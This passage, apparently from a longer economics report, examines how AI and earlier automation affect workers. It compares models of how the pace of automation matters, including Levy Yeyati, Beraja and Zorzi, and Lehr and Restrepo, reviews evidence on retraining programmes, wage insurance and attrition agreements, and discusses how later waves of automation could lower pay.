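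The effect depends on machines suiting junior work more than senior work. If they take senior tasks instead, juniors become more valuable and more people enter the career. The effect can persist even when juniors are not the only future seniors. When Asriyan and colleagues assumed that inexperienced people could go straight into senior jobs at lower productivity, the loss could become larger because more people skipped the training. Limits on borrowing could make the loss larger or smaller.

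The AI evidence fits the model's outcome better than its mechanism. In the model, every young person who wants a junior job can get one, and some turn it down because the pay has dropped. In the ADP records, base pay has barely changed and firms are hiring fewer people. A shortage of experienced workers could still follow if firms offer too few junior jobs. In other economists' models, firms do offer too few, because a firm that trains a beginner may lose the benefit when that person leaves for a competitor.

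The effect also depends on what entrants do instead. In the model they learn nothing from it, which may be roughly right for restaurant work but not for secretarial work in the 1920s, or for Germans who went to university instead of a factory. Firms can also change how beginners learn. Lorica reports that the accounting firm EY is trying longer residencies that move new staff more quickly towards judgement and real projects. If such training works, a firm can automate first drafts and routine checks and still have experienced people in twenty years, though it has to pay for training that beginners used to get by doing the work.

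## The case that slower, staged automation gives workers time

A firm that automates its beginners' work may need years to find another way to train them, and a displaced worker may need years to learn another occupation. Automating the easiest work first does not by itself provide those years, because the time people have before the next tasks are automated depends on the pace of automation rather than its order. When the price of software for the clerk's job fell faster, automating the disputes became worthwhile two years sooner, though still after the typing.

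Slow automation can help workers even if jobs aren't automated in a sensible order. If machines took over jobs at random but ten years apart, people would have plenty of time to adjust. The argument that staging helps workers is therefore mostly about pace.

Dario Amodei makes a prominent public version of this case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei, whose company sells AI, repeats his prediction that it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He accepts that many companies will adopt AI slowly, but writes that this will "merely buy us time". As further "ways to buy time", he wants AI companies to steer customers towards doing more with the same staff instead of the same work with fewer people, employers to reassign people before laying them off, and governments to tax the gains.

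Amodei expects AI to be able to do everything eventually, so he sees the time mainly as a chance for societies to work out how people will live then, and less as a chance for workers to change jobs. He also gives a reason to expect short intervals: AI developers collect the tasks a model fails at and train the next model on them, which he says often removes a weakness within months. By May he sounded more relaxed about the labour market. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying of the economy, "Things are fungible. They tend to move."

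He does not estimate how much time workers need. Three economic models come closer to an answer, and in each, a slower pace might help for a different reason. All three assume that machines take over one group of jobs and never reach another, so they test the pace of a single wave of automation and leave out later waves that could affect workers in their new jobs.

### A queue for new work

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two economies that reach the same level of automation at different speeds. In both, automation starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. The share of the final level already reached, a, grows each year by κ × a × (1 − a), where κ is the adoption speed. Each automated task in the model employed one worker, so a final level of 40 per cent displaces 40 per cent of workers at any speed. Displacement is fastest at the halfway point, when the yearly rate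 is the final level × κ ÷ 4. With a final level of 40 per cent, that peak is 2 per cent of workers a year when κ is 0.2 and 4 per cent when κ is 0.4.

Displaced workers queue for the jobs that aren't automated. For now, we assume that nobody gives up looking. The table shows how long the queue gets under three assumptions about how quickly people find new work.

| | Adoption speed 0.2 | Adoption speed 0.4 |
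|---|---|---|
| Time from 10 to 90 per cent of the final level | 22 years | 11 years |
| Peak displacement, per year | 2% of workers | 4% of workers |
| Longest queue if a fifth of it finds work each year | 8.6% of workers | 14.2% of workers |
| Longest queue if two-fifths of it finds work each year | 4.8% of workers | 8.6% of workers |
| Longest queue if 2% of all workers can retrain each year | none | 10.7% of workers |

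If a fifth of the queue finds work each year, the bottom of the range Levy Yeyati considers realistic, doubling the speed of automation lengthens the queue from about one worker in twelve to one in seven. But the average wait is five years at both speeds, because the same share of the queue leaves each year whatever its length. A slower pace only spreads the same total waiting over more years. On this assumption, it helps workers only if a long queue is itself harmful.

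The last row assumes a fixed number of training places instead. At the slower speed, new arrivals never exceed the places, so nobody waits. At the faster speed, arrivals exceed the places for almost nine years, and someone who joins when the backlog is largest waits more than five years. The benefit of a slower pace therefore depends on whether retraining can expand as the queue grows. Levy Yeyati describes retraining capacity as finite, but his equations set it at a fixed share of the queue, as in the third and fourth rows.

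In his full model, long queues do harm because some people leave the workforce for good. They are more likely to leave when new arrivals outnumber the people finding work, and when crowding lowers pay in the jobs they hope to get.

Levy Yeyati simulates an economy in which machines displace 35 per cent of workers. On the slow path, automation takes about 29 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, and 93.2 per cent of people are still in the workforce at the end. On the fast path, it takes a little over four years, and 85.3 per cent remain. About a fifth of displaced workers never work again on the slow path, compared with about two-fifths on the fast path.

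These figures depend on how he models workers giving up. He measures crowding as new arrivals divided by the number of people finding work. That ratio is highest when the queue first forms, so the simulated workers are most likely to give up near the beginning, when few people are waiting. One would expect people to drop out after a long search instead. The model also assumes that nobody who gives up ever comes back, although the employment rate of American factory workers hit by Chinese imports mostly recovered.

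In one of his results, total labour income, added up from the start, is higher on the fast path until about year 76, but this total includes only pay in the jobs that machines never reach. On the slow path, far more people are still earning wages in the old jobs during the first few decades. If those jobs paid what the others did at the start, the missing wages would come to about six years' pay for every worker in the economy, much more than the fast path's lead at any point.

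Levy Yeyati also calculates a best speed of 0.36, which balances earlier gains in output against the costs of unemployment and permanent exit. His illustrative market speed is 0.90. Automation would go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in about 12 years at the best speed and about 5 years at the market speed. The market goes too fast in the model because a firm that displaces workers does not bear the cost of the longer queue, the people who give up, or the lower pay of those already in the other jobs.

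The argument that the market automates too fast is reasonable, but the size of the gap between the market speed and the best speed is mostly assumed. Levy Yeyati's range for actual AI adoption, based on business surveys, is 0.3 to 0.6, so the best speed may be close to the current one. He treats permanent exit from the workforce as five times as costly to society as unemployment. He also proposes setting the cost of exit to match the gap, so the model cannot be evidence of the gap's size. His main version leaves out the extra demand for workers that higher output brings, which he acknowledges overstates the case for intervening.

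Even at the best speed, 0.36, about 11 per cent of the working-age population leave work permanently. A planner in the model accepts this because slower automation would delay the gains in output.

### Faster retraining or slower machines

In Levy Yeyati's model, the better an economy is at moving people into new work, the faster it should automate. In the table, an adoption speed of 0.4 with two-fifths of the queue finding work each year produces the same longest queue, 8.6 per cent, as a speed of 0.2 with one-fifth. But the queue ends in half the time, and the economy gets the machines' output sooner. He recommends that governments "invest in retraining capacity and then let adoption accelerate" rather than hold automation back.

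The case for a slow pace therefore depends on retraining capacity. An economy has little reason to halve its adoption speed if it can double that capacity, but a strong reason if it cannot. Evidence from outside the model is needed to determine whether real retraining programmes can achieve anything like that.

In the model, adding capacity before the peak is more useful than adding it in response, because many people have already given up by the time the later places open. The slow start of the S-curve gives a government a chance to prepare but also makes preparation look unnecessary. At a speed of 0.4, the first tenth of the automation takes many years, and then half of all the displacement happens in about five and a half years.

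Employers can also keep people out of the queue by retraining them for other jobs in the same company. If they did this for half of the workers they displaced, the longest queue at the faster speed would fall from 14.2 to 7.1 per cent, shorter than the longest queue at the slower speed. German factories moved many of their workers this way, and Levy Yeyati suggests subsidising such retraining.

### Workers who cannot borrow

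A slower pace can help even when no workers are stuck in a queue. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from the fact that a displaced worker's income typically falls sharply and then partly recovers. The worker would like to borrow against the recovery, but banks seldom lend much to people who have just lost a job.

Suppose that automating a task costs an assembler $100 of pay this year and brings him $120 more in five years, once he has moved to a job that machines have made more productive. If he could borrow $100 at 2 per cent, he would repay about $110 and come out $10 ahead. If he can't borrow, he must cut his spending by $100 in the year when he has least to spend, and he might well prefer to keep the $100 now and give up the $120 later. The firm compares present costs with future profits at the market interest rate, so it automates the task.

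Slower automation gives displaced workers who cannot borrow more income early and less later, as a loan would. Beraja and Zorzi therefore call fast automation inefficient as well as unequal. In their basic model, a tax on automation combined with labour-market programmes can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. Even a government that did not care about inequality would still want to slow automation while workers moved to new jobs, and then stop intervening.

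They also fit a more detailed version of the model to American data from 1980 onwards. In it, about half of all jobs are in occupations that machines can take over, and pay in those occupations eventually falls about 36 per cent behind pay in the others. Workers who change occupation lose 18 per cent of their productivity. The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5 per cent, rises to roughly 7 per cent over a decade and falls to about zero by the twenty-fifth year. The tax increases the time automation takes to get halfway to its final level from 16 years to 22.

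The gains are small. For workers in the automated occupations, the tax is worth as much as a permanent 0.80 per cent rise in their spending, or about $400 a year for someone who spends $50,000. Workers in other occupations lose the equivalent of 0.19 per cent, and people who start work later lose 0.08 per cent, because the tax lowers the value of firms and the dividends they pay. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent. Some people lose in this version because it includes the tax without the labour-market programmes.

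In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi estimated an overall gain of 4 per cent from slowing automation, twenty times their published estimate. They still conclude that slowing automation helps, and in the published version the gain stays between 0.19 and 0.29 per cent when they change their assumptions about savings, job mobility or how quickly machines wear out. They report larger gains when the pay gap between occupations opens faster than it did after 1980, which matters for AI because it could displace people faster than the machines of the 1980s did.

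A government could instead give displaced workers money. Beraja and Zorzi agree that this would be better if it were possible, since workers would not need to borrow and no machines would be delayed. They calculate that matching the benefit of the tax would take a payment worth about $19,000 to the average worker in the automated occupations, or about three and a half months' average earnings. For the American workforce of 1980, the total would be roughly $1.1 trillion. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by imports, had a budget of $551 million in 2022, which is worth about $28 billion in the model if it continues every year.

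Cash would cost far more than governments now spend, but that doesn't mean it is a worse policy. Taxpayers would see the $1.1 trillion, whereas the cost of the tax is spread thinly over lower output, dividends and wages, so a government might choose the tax because its cost is harder to see.

### A temporary tax on machines

The third model, from Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), assumes that firms adopt machines efficiently and does not rely on queues or limits on borrowing. Lehr and Restrepo argue that automation shifts income from people who are temporarily poorer to people who are richer, and that a dollar matters more to the poorer group. Anyone who does not care about that difference has no reason to accept their tax on automation, though Beraja and Zorzi's argument could still persuade them.

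In the model, a tax on robots raises the pay of workers who compete with them, because those workers can earn only as much as the robot costs for the same work. If a robot does an hour's welding for $20, welders earn $20. A 10 per cent tax on the robot raises their pay to $22 while they look for other work. As welders leave or retire, fewer people benefit from the tax, so the government phases it out.

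The tax does little damage to output at first because it stops only the least valuable, or "so-so", automation. If a worker costs $30 an hour, a firm facing a 7 per cent tax will still switch to software that costs $6 or even $27. It will not switch to software that costs $29, because the tax raises that to $31.03. Society then loses a saving of only $1 an hour. Firms still automate the easiest tasks first, but they wait longer to automate the marginal ones.

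Lehr and Restrepo apply this to the computers and machines that took over routine office, sales, production and transport work in the United States from the mid-1980s. Their main estimate is that the best tax would have been 7.5 to 10 per cent from 1985 to 1995, falling to as little as 1 per cent by 2020. In the detailed results, the starting rate ranges from 7 to 16 per cent, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks with one another. In the most cautious case, the tax starts at 7 per cent and falls to 2.5 per cent by 2010.

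Without a tax, automation left the affected workers 1 to 3 per cent worse off over their lives and made everyone else about 8 per cent better off. The tax improves the affected workers' outcome by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a small gain, and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points. These effects are several times larger than those Beraja and Zorzi found. Most of the benefit is a transfer from everyone else to the affected workers.

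Lehr and Restrepo also have evidence on what workers could do with extra time. To fit the wage histories of Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, their model has to assume that only 2.7 per cent of workers in automated jobs move out each year. At that rate, a five-year delay would let about one worker in eight move before automation. Even after 22 years, the length of Levy Yeyati's slower path in the table, more than half would still be in those jobs unless they had retired. The rate isn't directly comparable with Levy Yeyati's, because his queue consists of people without jobs, while Lehr and Restrepo follow people who mostly still have one. But the low rate suggests that few workers leave an occupation just because its pay is falling.

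Most of the benefit of a delay in this model therefore comes from workers earning and saving more in the meantime, and relatively little from changing jobs. When workers can save, the best policy delays almost all automation for four or five years. Lehr and Restrepo compare this to announcing a technology and promising to introduce it later. That much notice could let a worker pay off a mortgage or a 58-year-old reach retirement, while a few weeks' notice of a layoff is too short for either.

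In the model, new workers start their careers in occupations that machines have not affected, and they have no trouble getting in. The evidence on young workers and AI is less encouraging. If entrants do have trouble finding a first job, slower automation may help them too, but the model does not estimate how much.

### Objections to slowing down

A tax that holds up pay in a declining occupation also gives people less reason to leave it. Lehr and Restrepo model this by assuming that the tax reduces workers' efforts to move by 10, 20 or 50 per cent. The best tax still starts at a substantial rate, because few workers could have moved in the first years. It then falls faster, and in some cases becomes a subsidy for automation by 2020, which makes staying less attractive. The objection therefore supports a shorter tax rather than no tax. The government would also have to end the tax as promised,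 even though the workers it protects will want it to continue.

Lost output is a stronger objection to slowing invention than to taxing automation. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that overall welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower if machines had improved at half the speed, with no tax. Slower invention makes every machine worse, including those that save a great deal, and raises no revenue. A tax stops only marginal projects, and the government can return the proceeds to households. In their model, faster invention always makes the economy better off when the right tax is in place. The case for gradual adoption therefore doesn't support slowing AI research, at least as far as jobs are concerned.

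These taxes suit machines that get cheaper slowly. Lehr and Restrepo assume that the savings from automating routine work reached 30 per cent over about two decades, or roughly 1.5 points a year. A 7 per cent tax offsets about five years of that progress, which is why it delays automation by four or five years. If a machine's cost falls by 10 per cent a year instead, the same tax delays the point at which the machine becomes cheaper than a worker by about eight months. If the cost falls by 30 per cent a year, the delay is about ten weeks. A five-year delay would require a tax of about 70 per cent in the first case and almost 500 per cent in the second.

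A tax of 5 to 10 per cent would therefore do little to slow software that improves as quickly as AI has. Firms also need time to reorganise their work around new software, and a tax might lengthen that time, but neither model of taxation was built for such rapid change. A direct limit, such as a rule that an employer must give two years' notice before replacing a group of workers, would not weaken as machines got cheaper. But it would delay the most valuable automation as much as the least valuable, whereas a tax would delay the most valuable less.

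Governments could also start by cutting subsidies for automation. Beraja and Zorzi note that many tax systems already favour investment in machines, and that their results call for lowering this support temporarily, not necessarily for a net tax on automation. South Korea reduced its tax credits for automation, Nevada put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles, and the canton of Geneva considered a tax on automated cashiers. Chinese cities subsidised robots instead, though a shortage of workers there weakens the case for slowing down.

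Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer with these models, because none of them includes a rival country that automates while the first one waits. Amodei calls substantially slowing the development of powerful AI "fundamentally untenable" because if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on. But a country could develop AI at full speed and still tax its use in offices and warehouses, although the tax would cut the sales that help pay for development.

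The more immediate danger for workers is that customers will buy from wherever the machines are. A tax on robots would have put at risk the export growth that probably protected jobs in Japan and Germany, and a Korean one would give Hyundai another reason to invest in the US state of Georgia. A tax is safer for work that has to happen near the customer, such as care or parcel delivery. Invoices can be processed anywhere, so a tax on the software that processes them might send a clerk's job abroad before it gave the clerk any extra time.

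## Whether the time was used: retraining, wage insurance and attrition agreements

Extra years help a clerk or an assembler only if they can use them, for example to learn another occupation, find a lasting job or save enough to retire. Americans first argued about this in the late 1950s, when automation became a political worry. In those years, unions and employers on the docks and in meatpacking tried to pay for the adjustment through two labour agreements.

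### The West Coast docks

Pacific coast dockworkers had won rules on how much cargo a sling could carry, how many men worked a ship and how often they handled each load. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, leaders of their union, the ILWU, had concluded that they could not hold off machines indefinitely. They asked for a shorter day at the same take-home pay, better pensions and a guaranteed weekly income if machines reduced the work.

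In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union agreed that shipping employers could change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring "unnecessary men". A crew loading cargo by hand still needed at least 13 men, but one whose machines put the cargo in place could have nine. If the two sides disagreed about crew sizes for a new method, the employer could impose its own number and go to arbitration afterwards. Hyundai's union wanted the opposite arrangement in 2026, with a veto for the union.

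In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. Part of it guaranteed dockworkers a set number of paid hours a week, and the rest paid for benefits such as early retirement. The guarantee applied only if machines or new methods had cut dockworkers' hours, so it paid nothing in an ordinary slump. If the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion.

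The agreement gave the dockworkers time by protecting their incomes, but it did not slow the introduction of machines. It covered "all present fully registered" men, "minus attrition", so the protected group could only shrink. Casual workers and anyone hired later had no claim on the fund.

The fund never had to pay the wage guarantee. Trade with Asia grew quickly in the 1960s, and Air Freight News (2023) credits the agreement with helping West Coast ports to win container traffic. When the agreement ended in 1966, the fully registered men shared the unspent money. The guarantee lapsed just before containers changed most of the work, and the union won a new one only after a long strike in 1971 and 1972. By 1980 fewer dockworkers handled several times as much cargo as in 1960.

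Much of the dockworkers' protection came from growing trade, so the agreement is weak evidence that such a fund could support people through a real loss of work. The agreement did give the union a reason to accept machines that it might otherwise have fought. A much later contract made a similar exchange. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions* reports that it guaranteed unionised dockworkers a job until retirement, while employers could bring in new technology and did not have to refill positions.

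### The Armour automation fund

Armour, one of the largest American meatpackers, was closing old plants and modernising others. Its 1959 contract with two unions set up a $500,000 fund to help retrain and relocate workers who lost their jobs to automation, as Time magazine reported. A committee of managers and union representatives ran the fund under a neutral chairman, Clark Kerr, the president of the University of California.

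When Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant in 1960, the committee offered retraining to more than 400 workers. About 170 applied, and testers accepted only about 60 as likely to benefit, roughly one in seven of those offered retraining. These figures cover one plant and don't measure how many people found work through the training.

The fund held only $500,000, or about $5.5 million in today's money. That would put about 700 people through a modern training course at $8,000 each and leave nothing for moving expenses. Armour kept closing plants through the 1960s, and newer packers built plants in rural areas where labour was cheaper. Meatpacking workers earned more than the manufacturing average in the 1970s and well below it by the 1990s, so those who retrained for another industry may have been better off than those who moved to another packing plant.

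Some historians think that such programmes mainly served employers. LAWCHA's *Rethinking Employee Retraining* (2026), published by an association of labour historians, examines the retraining centre at a Ford plant in Milpitas, California, that closed in the 1980s. It argues that the centre succeeded by taking the politics out of Ford's decision to close, because the promise of a second career depended on workers continuing to cooperate with management. This suggests why a company might keep paying for a programme that placed few people, but it does not settle whether the training worked.

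### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States ran a much larger test of retraining for people who had lost jobs to imports. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which ran from 1962 to 2022, paid for approved courses and extended unemployment benefits for up to three years, as long as the worker was training.

The effect of training is hard to measure because people who retrain may differ from those who don't. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) addressed this with data on about 300,000 displaced workers, comparing similar groups whose applications went to different government investigators. The investigators decided whether imports had caused each layoff, and some approved more cases than others, so similar groups could get different answers.

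Workers who joined the programme gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. But the yearly gain shrank, and by the tenth year both groups earned the same.

Hyman attributes the fading of the gains to skills going out of date. Most of the courses were vocational and shorter than a college degree, and the gains faded only in states where training was brief. In the areas with the highest unemployment, workers in the programme were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. American factory workers hit by Chinese imports had mostly stayed where they were, so the programme got some people to move who otherwise would not have.

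The programme's two years of training and benefits came to about $50,000 a person, as much as the ten-year gain, although the benefits are a transfer to the worker and not a cost to the country as a whole. Hyman estimates a yearly rate of return between zero and 9.1 per cent and regards this as a lower bound. An earlier official evaluation found little effect, but it followed workers for only four years, and many of them finished training during the Great Recession.

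The programme was also small, and its annual spending never reached $1 billion. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that the programme spent $9.2 billion on about 341,000 people between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each. About 1.1 million Americans a year lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025, and giving all of them the same help would cost about $30 billion a year.

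The programme did not cover workers displaced by machines unless trade was also involved. Investigators had to separate the effects of imports from those of automation at the same firm, which took considerable discretion. Hyman could study the programme only because investigators decided similar cases differently. A programme reserved for people displaced by AI would have the same problem, probably worse, since a company can give any reason it likes for abolishing a position. The dock agreement also depended on the cause of the loss, because it covered hours lost to machines but not those lost to a slump.

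### Wage insurance

Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could instead choose wage insurance, which did not require them to train. If their new job paid no more than $50,000, they received half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year.

Using records of 76,500 workers, Hyman and his co-authors compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after the qualifying age of 50. Rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which would distort the comparison, so they subtracted the difference at that age among workers whose firms had been refused trade assistance.

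During the first two years, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than workers just under the age limit. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than the $68,630 the younger group earned. Almost all of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Eligible workers spent about four months less out of work in total, and they did not end up in worse-paid jobs. By the fourth year the effect on employment had disappeared.

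The government got its money back because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. Hyman and colleagues warn that this might not hold for a much larger programme. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people claiming unemployment benefits were eligible, too few to affect other people's chances of finding work. If millions of people had the subsidy, some of them would take jobs that other applicants would have got.

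Wage insurance covers only a small part of a lasting loss. An assembler who earned $50,000 and found a new job at $37,500 would take a 25 per cent cut, similar to the long-term loss in Pennsylvania. He would receive $6,250 in the first year and $3,750 in the second, when he would reach the $10,000 maximum. Over six years, he would lose $75,000 in pay and get back only that $10,000.

These results don't support giving displaced workers more time out of work, since the people who gained were those who went back sooner. None of these programmes tested giving workers more time in their old jobs before a layoff. Armour's retraining and Trade Adjustment Assistance generally began once a worker's job had gone or was about to go, so it is largely unknown whether people would use several years' warning to retrain while still employed. Workers left automated occupations at a low rate in Lehr and Restrepo's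 model, which suggests that many would not.

### Training for jobs that employers want to fill

Ordinary retraining does a little good on average. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomised American studies and finds that being offered a place raises a person's chance of employment by two to three percentage points, so a programme has to offer 33 to 50 places to put one more person in work. In Levy Yeyati's model, governments could let automation run twice as fast if they doubled the rate at which displaced people found new work. By comparison, if 60 of every 100 people would have found a job anyway, ordinary training raises that to 62 or 63.

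Some programmes do much better by working with employers in one sector, such as health care or information technology, and training people for jobs those employers are trying to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) examined four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants. In the three evaluations of training lasting a year or less, people offered a place earned 14 to 39 per cent more in the second year after entering the study than people who were not offered one. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, with little change in how many people worked. Katz and his co-authors think employers provide too little of this training themselves because they fear losing trainees to rivals.

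The best-documented case is Per Scholas, which trains low-income New Yorkers in computer support for 15 weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 700 applicants to the programme or to a group that could use only other services. Arnold Ventures funded the long-term follow-up, and its *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports that people offered a place earned about $42,000 (16 per cent) more over ten years than the other group. The programme cost about $8,000 per person. Those offered a place still earned over $5,000 a year more in the seventh and eighth years, but in the ninth and tenth the gap fell to between $2,000 and $2,500 a year and could have been due to chance.

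The model has not worked as well at other organisations. Four organisations tried it in the WorkAdvance trial, and MDRC, which ran the trial, found that only Per Scholas had clearly raised average earnings in 2017 and 2018. Per Scholas was the only one of the four with long experience of this kind of training.

Longer courses may have longer-lasting effects. Project QUEST in San Antonio supports people through one to three years of full-time study at local colleges, mostly for health care jobs such as nursing. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* reports earnings 20 per cent higher in the ninth year and 15 per cent higher in the eleventh, though the second figure is less certain. Hyman found that gains faded where training was brief, so the two results together suggest that retraining takes a year or more of study for its gains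 to last. A few weeks' notice does not give a worker that much time, or an income to live on while studying.

All of these programmes chose their trainees. Per Scholas looks for applicants who can finish the course but could not easily find a good job without it. Most participants in the four evaluations were out of work or poorly paid, and in the Per Scholas trial their average age was 31. People offered a place at Per Scholas earned about $41,000 in the seventh year, which was a large improvement for them but could be a pay cut for a 55-year-old assembler. Armour's testers turned away nearly two-thirds of applicants, and a modern programme that took every displaced worker would probably have weaker results than one that chose its trainees.

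### Who pays and who is left out

The table compares the programmes by who bore the cost of adjustment, including the part that no programme covered.

| Programme | Who paid | Who qualified | Who still bore a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docks agreement, 1960 | Shipping employers | Fully registered dockworkers and clerks | Casual workers and later applicants |
| Armour fund, 1959 | Armour | Workers displaced by automation | Those judged unsuitable for training |
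| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Federal taxpayers | Workers displaced by trade | Workers displaced by machines alone |
| Wage insurance | Federal taxpayers, who recovered the cost | Workers displaced by trade, aged 50 or over | Younger workers, and older ones after two years |
| Sector training | Donors and public funds | Applicants who passed the screening | Those screened out |

Attrition agreements shift most of the remaining burden to new entrants, because the people who sign them already have jobs and future applicants have no vote. Hyundai's August 2026 settlement is unusual in setting aside jobs for people outside the factory, with 500 new hires. Of the programmes in the table, only sector training is open to someone who has never had a steady job.

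Even sector training may help one entrant at another's expense. If an employer has ten vacancies and hires ten Per Scholas graduates, the people it would otherwise have hired must look elsewhere, and a trial that compares individuals will mostly miss their loss. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested for this kind of displacement in France by varying how many young jobseekers in each area received help with finding work. Part of the gain came from jobs that would otherwise have gone to jobseekers in the same area who had not received help.

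Rachel Lipson, a former US government adviser, argues that the right help for young people depends on why employers are not hiring them. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) describes four possible reasons from her paper: entrants might lack skills, fail to find the employers who want them, cost too much for what they can do, or face too few openings. Training addresses only the lack of skills. If firms have stopped hiring juniors because software does the junior work, a better-trained applicant can get a job only by taking one that would have gone to another applicant.

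### Programmes aimed at AI

No programme designed for workers displaced by AI appears to have reported results yet. The largest new one in the United States is RAISE US, a non-profit founded by Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana. It started in June with more than $500 million and will run its first pilots in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. At $8,000 per person, $500 million would train about 62,000 people, fewer than 6% of the Americans who lose a long-held job each year.

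Other plans are still proposals. In October 2026 the economist Robert Litan published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, and Senate Democrats introduced a bill to widen unemployment insurance. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now. That trigger suits a recession better than AI's effects so far, because the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs could go on for years without lifting unemployment that high.

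The closest evidence on retraining for AI comes from ordinary government-funded courses. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues) studied 1.9 million periods of training between 2012 and 2024 and compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. People who sign up for training may be more determined than those who only ask for job-search help, so the true gain could be smaller. Employers were also unusually short of staff for part of that period.

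Most of the increase came from people moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses that taught them to work with AI. The gain therefore lasts only as long as the new occupation stays less exposed. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), Anthropic says that if AI became a general substitute for human labour across most of the economy, realistic amounts of retraining and help with moving might not restore full employment. Governments would then have to consider how fast companies introduce AI.

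## What later waves do to the jobs that were left

Retraining helps workers only while machines stay out of the new occupation. The gains of workers who remain in their jobs are equally at risk, because they come from doing the part of the work that machines can't do. If a later wave automates that part too, their pay can fall below its level before automation began.

### Automating the last step

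*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two necessary steps. People and machines can replace one another within each step, but doing more of one step can't make up for too little of the other. Improving the machines makes the people who do the other step more valuable when machines can do only one, but lowers the value of human work when machines can do both.

Suppose an invoice needs an hour of typing and an hour of settling disputes, the customer pays $60, and a clerk does both for $30 an hour. Software that does the typing for $6 leaves $54 for the clerk's hour on the dispute. If that software gets cheaper and costs $1, the clerk's hour is worth $59. But at $30 an hour no firm would buy software that settles disputes for $45, and at $54 it would. Once firms can buy it, none will pay a clerk more than $45. If its price falls to $27, the clerk earns less than before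 any automation. (The example keeps the customer's price at $60. Competition would lower it, so the clerk's raise would be smaller.)

Growiec's main illustration is photography. Kodak employed almost 145,300 people at its peak, after decades of automating parts of its business. Instagram began in 2010 with a founding team of fifteen, and Facebook bought it two years later for over $1 billion. Growiec also contrasts the bookseller Borders, which automated its stock records and invoices, with Amazon, which he describes as delivering a book without any human input.

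Instagram and Amazon each automated some steps completely, but people elsewhere do the rest. People still assemble the phones that take Instagram's pictures, and Amazon has almost 1.2 million American employees. Automation can therefore eliminate a particular job, such as a shop assistant's, while the industry keeps hiring warehouse workers.

In Growiec's model, if one essential step always needs people, workers' share of the economy's income rises towards 100 per cent in the long run, but economic growth eventually stops unless the workforce grows or gets more productive. If machines can do every step, growth continues and workers' share falls towards zero. The step that protects workers also limits output, so firms have a strong reason to automate it.

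### Pay that rises, peaks and falls

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh show how pay could change as automation advances. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and machines take over the tasks that need the least computing first. They assume that production needs the whole range of tasks and that one machine does as much as one worker on any automated task.

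In one calculation they hold the numbers of machines and workers fixed and raise the share of tasks that machines can do from zero to 100 per cent. The table shows the results of their formulas for the two cases they chose, with output and pay both equal to 1 before any automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, one machine per worker | Pay, one machine per worker | Output, ten machines per worker | Pay, ten machines per worker |
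|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 7.30 | 6.62 |
| 85% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 9.55 | 6.03 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 10.97 | 1.59 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 11.00 | 1.00 |

With one machine per worker, pay rises by almost half until machines can do about 29 per cent of the tasks. When they can do half, pay is back where it began, although output has doubled. With ten machines per worker, pay rises almost sevenfold until machines can do about 82 per cent of the tasks, then falls 85 per cent by the time they can do 91 per cent. The second case also assumes that tasks are harder to substitute for one another, which makes the rise and the fall steeper.

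Pay rises at first because machines are plentiful for the few tasks they can do, so output depends on how much people get done in the others. As machines become able to do more tasks, workers crowd into the remaining ones, and the same number of machines is spread over more tasks. Eventually people are no scarcer than machines and earn what a machine earns for the same work.

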